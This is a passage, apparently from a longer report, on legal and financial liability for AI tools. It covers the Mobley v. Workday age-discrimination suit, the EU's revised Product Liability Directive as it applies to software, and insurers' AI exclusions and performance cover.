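The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a history of the case, records the two dismissals. The surviving federal claims rest on disparate impact, meaning that a seemingly neutral practice puts one group at an unjustified disadvantage. According to HR Dive, Workday says two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that applicants can't bring such claims under the age discrimination law. In the latest ruling, which Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported on 6 July 2026, Lin refused to let Workday appeal this point immediately.

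In April 2025, the president ordered federal enforcers to stop using disparate impact, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Private lawsuits may therefore matter more now for disparate impact claims.

The California ruling could reach further than the federal ones. In *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood, lawyers who defend employers, explain that Lin held a vendor can be directly liable for its own part in hiring, even if its customers are not. She also allowed claims by people outside California, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters in the state.

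In November 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to reject the proposed class actions and to break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argued that two companies built the three disputed features on different data, that each employer chooses whether to switch them on, and that recruiters make the decisions. Workday also said it had found no evidence that the software scored most of the people in the group. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

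Workday also pointed out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had used a disputed feature and nearly 500 that hadn't. This is weak evidence that the features are harmless, since people who join such a lawsuit have nearly all been rejected by someone. It would be more useful to compare the rejection rates of older and younger applicants with and without each feature. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert couldn't analyse age because the data didn't include it.

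In the same lawsuit, the court let Workday withhold its bias-testing data under attorney-client privilege, Law360 reported in June 2026. A customer therefore can't count on a lawsuit to reveal test results that the vendor refused to share before the sale.

### Europe's new product liability rules

Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, people harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless. The directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or online. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under rules from 1985, which did not make clear whether software counted as a product.

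A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. A court can consider the product's instructions, its foreseeable uses, the other products it works with and its ability to keep learning after release. A colonoscopy tool that gave a patient with three small adenomas a ten-year follow-up interval could well be defective. The manufacturer couldn't escape liability to the patient merely because a clinician had also missed the error.

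Under the directive, people can claim compensation for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data. It doesn't by itself cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so someone rejected by a biased hiring tool, or a traveller in Moffatt's position, would have to claim under another law. By contrast, the recipe assistant is subject to few duties under the AI Act, but its maker could be liable under the directive if its advice poisons someone. The maker might argue that a recipe is information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product, and courts have not yet decided whether software's output counts as information in this sense.

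A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the product. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. So a vendor whose tool passed every test in January can still be liable if an update in March makes the tool miscount polyps.

The maker of a faulty component, which could include the model's developer, can also be liable. It has a defence if the fault lay in the design of the product around the component. If a vendor wrote a prompt that made a sound model apply the wrong country's guideline, the patient would have a claim against the vendor and probably not against the model developer. A hospital that builds a tool for its own use can also count as a manufacturer.

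An injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

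Organisations may need to keep evidence for many years. People usually have three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. Claims expire ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury took a long time to appear, as a cancer might. A hospital that deleted its logs after the AI Act's six-month minimum could not show which model version had read a patient's report.

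Each EU country has to put the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025, which has no effect until parliament passes it. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't sue a private company on the directive alone, so vendors have to check the law in each country where they sell. Once the directive applies, no contract or national law can take away an injured person's rights under it, although a vendor and its supplier can divide the cost between themselves.

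### Exclusions and new policies

In 2025, some insurers began to exclude claims involving AI. Older policies seldom mentioned AI, and companies may be wrong to assume that their existing insurance will pay such claims. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, for use from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion, covering almost any claim connected with AI, for its directors' and professional liability policies.

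In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to approve exclusions for AI-related claims. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time, so the requests don't show how many customers have lost cover. A deployer has to read its own policy to find out what is excluded. Under a broad exclusion, a hospital could lose cover for a claim even if AI had only drafted the appointment letter.

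Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI products since 2018. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses caused when an AI product performs worse than expected. For example, the policy could cover losses that result if a chatbot was right 95% of the time when Armilla assessed it but later only 85%. Such a policy might not have helped Air Canada, because its chatbot may have been giving the wrong answer about bereavement fares from its first day.

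Insurers that offer such cover ask what the application does, which model it uses, how it performed in tests, who checks its output and what has gone wrong before. Some test the product themselves or require a certificate. A deployer with a safety case and monitoring records already has most of the answers, but an insurer will also ask how much of a loss the supplier has agreed to bear.

### Whether insurance will make AI safer

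Supporters expect insurers to do for AI what they did for earlier technologies. In the nineteenth century, American insurers inspected steam boilers before covering them and helped fund Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products. Insurers can also charge careless customers more or refuse to cover them.

To charge the right price, though, the insurer has to know which customers are careless. Suppose 1 in 200 insured applications leads to a claim each year, and the average claim costs 2 million. The insurer needs 10,000 per policy to cover its losses. If it sells 200 policies, it has a 37% chance of seeing no claims in the first year. If it sees one claim, the data are compatible with a true cost of about 250 to 55,000 per policy.

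The insurer would need far more data to reward good practice. Suppose customers that test every new model version have half as many claims as those that don't. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the insurer would need about 9,400 policies in each group for a year. By then, most of the models would have changed. One faulty model could also cause claims from many customers at once, so past losses are a poor guide to how bad the worst year could be. This helps explain why some insurers prefer to exclude AI.

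Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. It has existed since the 1990s, yet researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, concluded in 2021 that it had done little to improve customers' security. Insurers lacked reliable data and, while competition was strong, had reason not to demand much of customers. They tightened their requirements after ransomware losses rose, which suggests that insurers can raise standards but may wait for expensive failures before doing so.

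If tests are informative enough, an insurer can use them to judge an AI tool's risk without waiting for claims. A trial of 600 colonoscopy cases takes a few weeks and can distinguish a tool that makes an error in one patient in 20 from one that does so in one in 200. Insurers could make cover depend on such tests and repeat them whenever the model changes. This would do little to help people who never make a claim, such as rejected applicants who don't know that software scored them.
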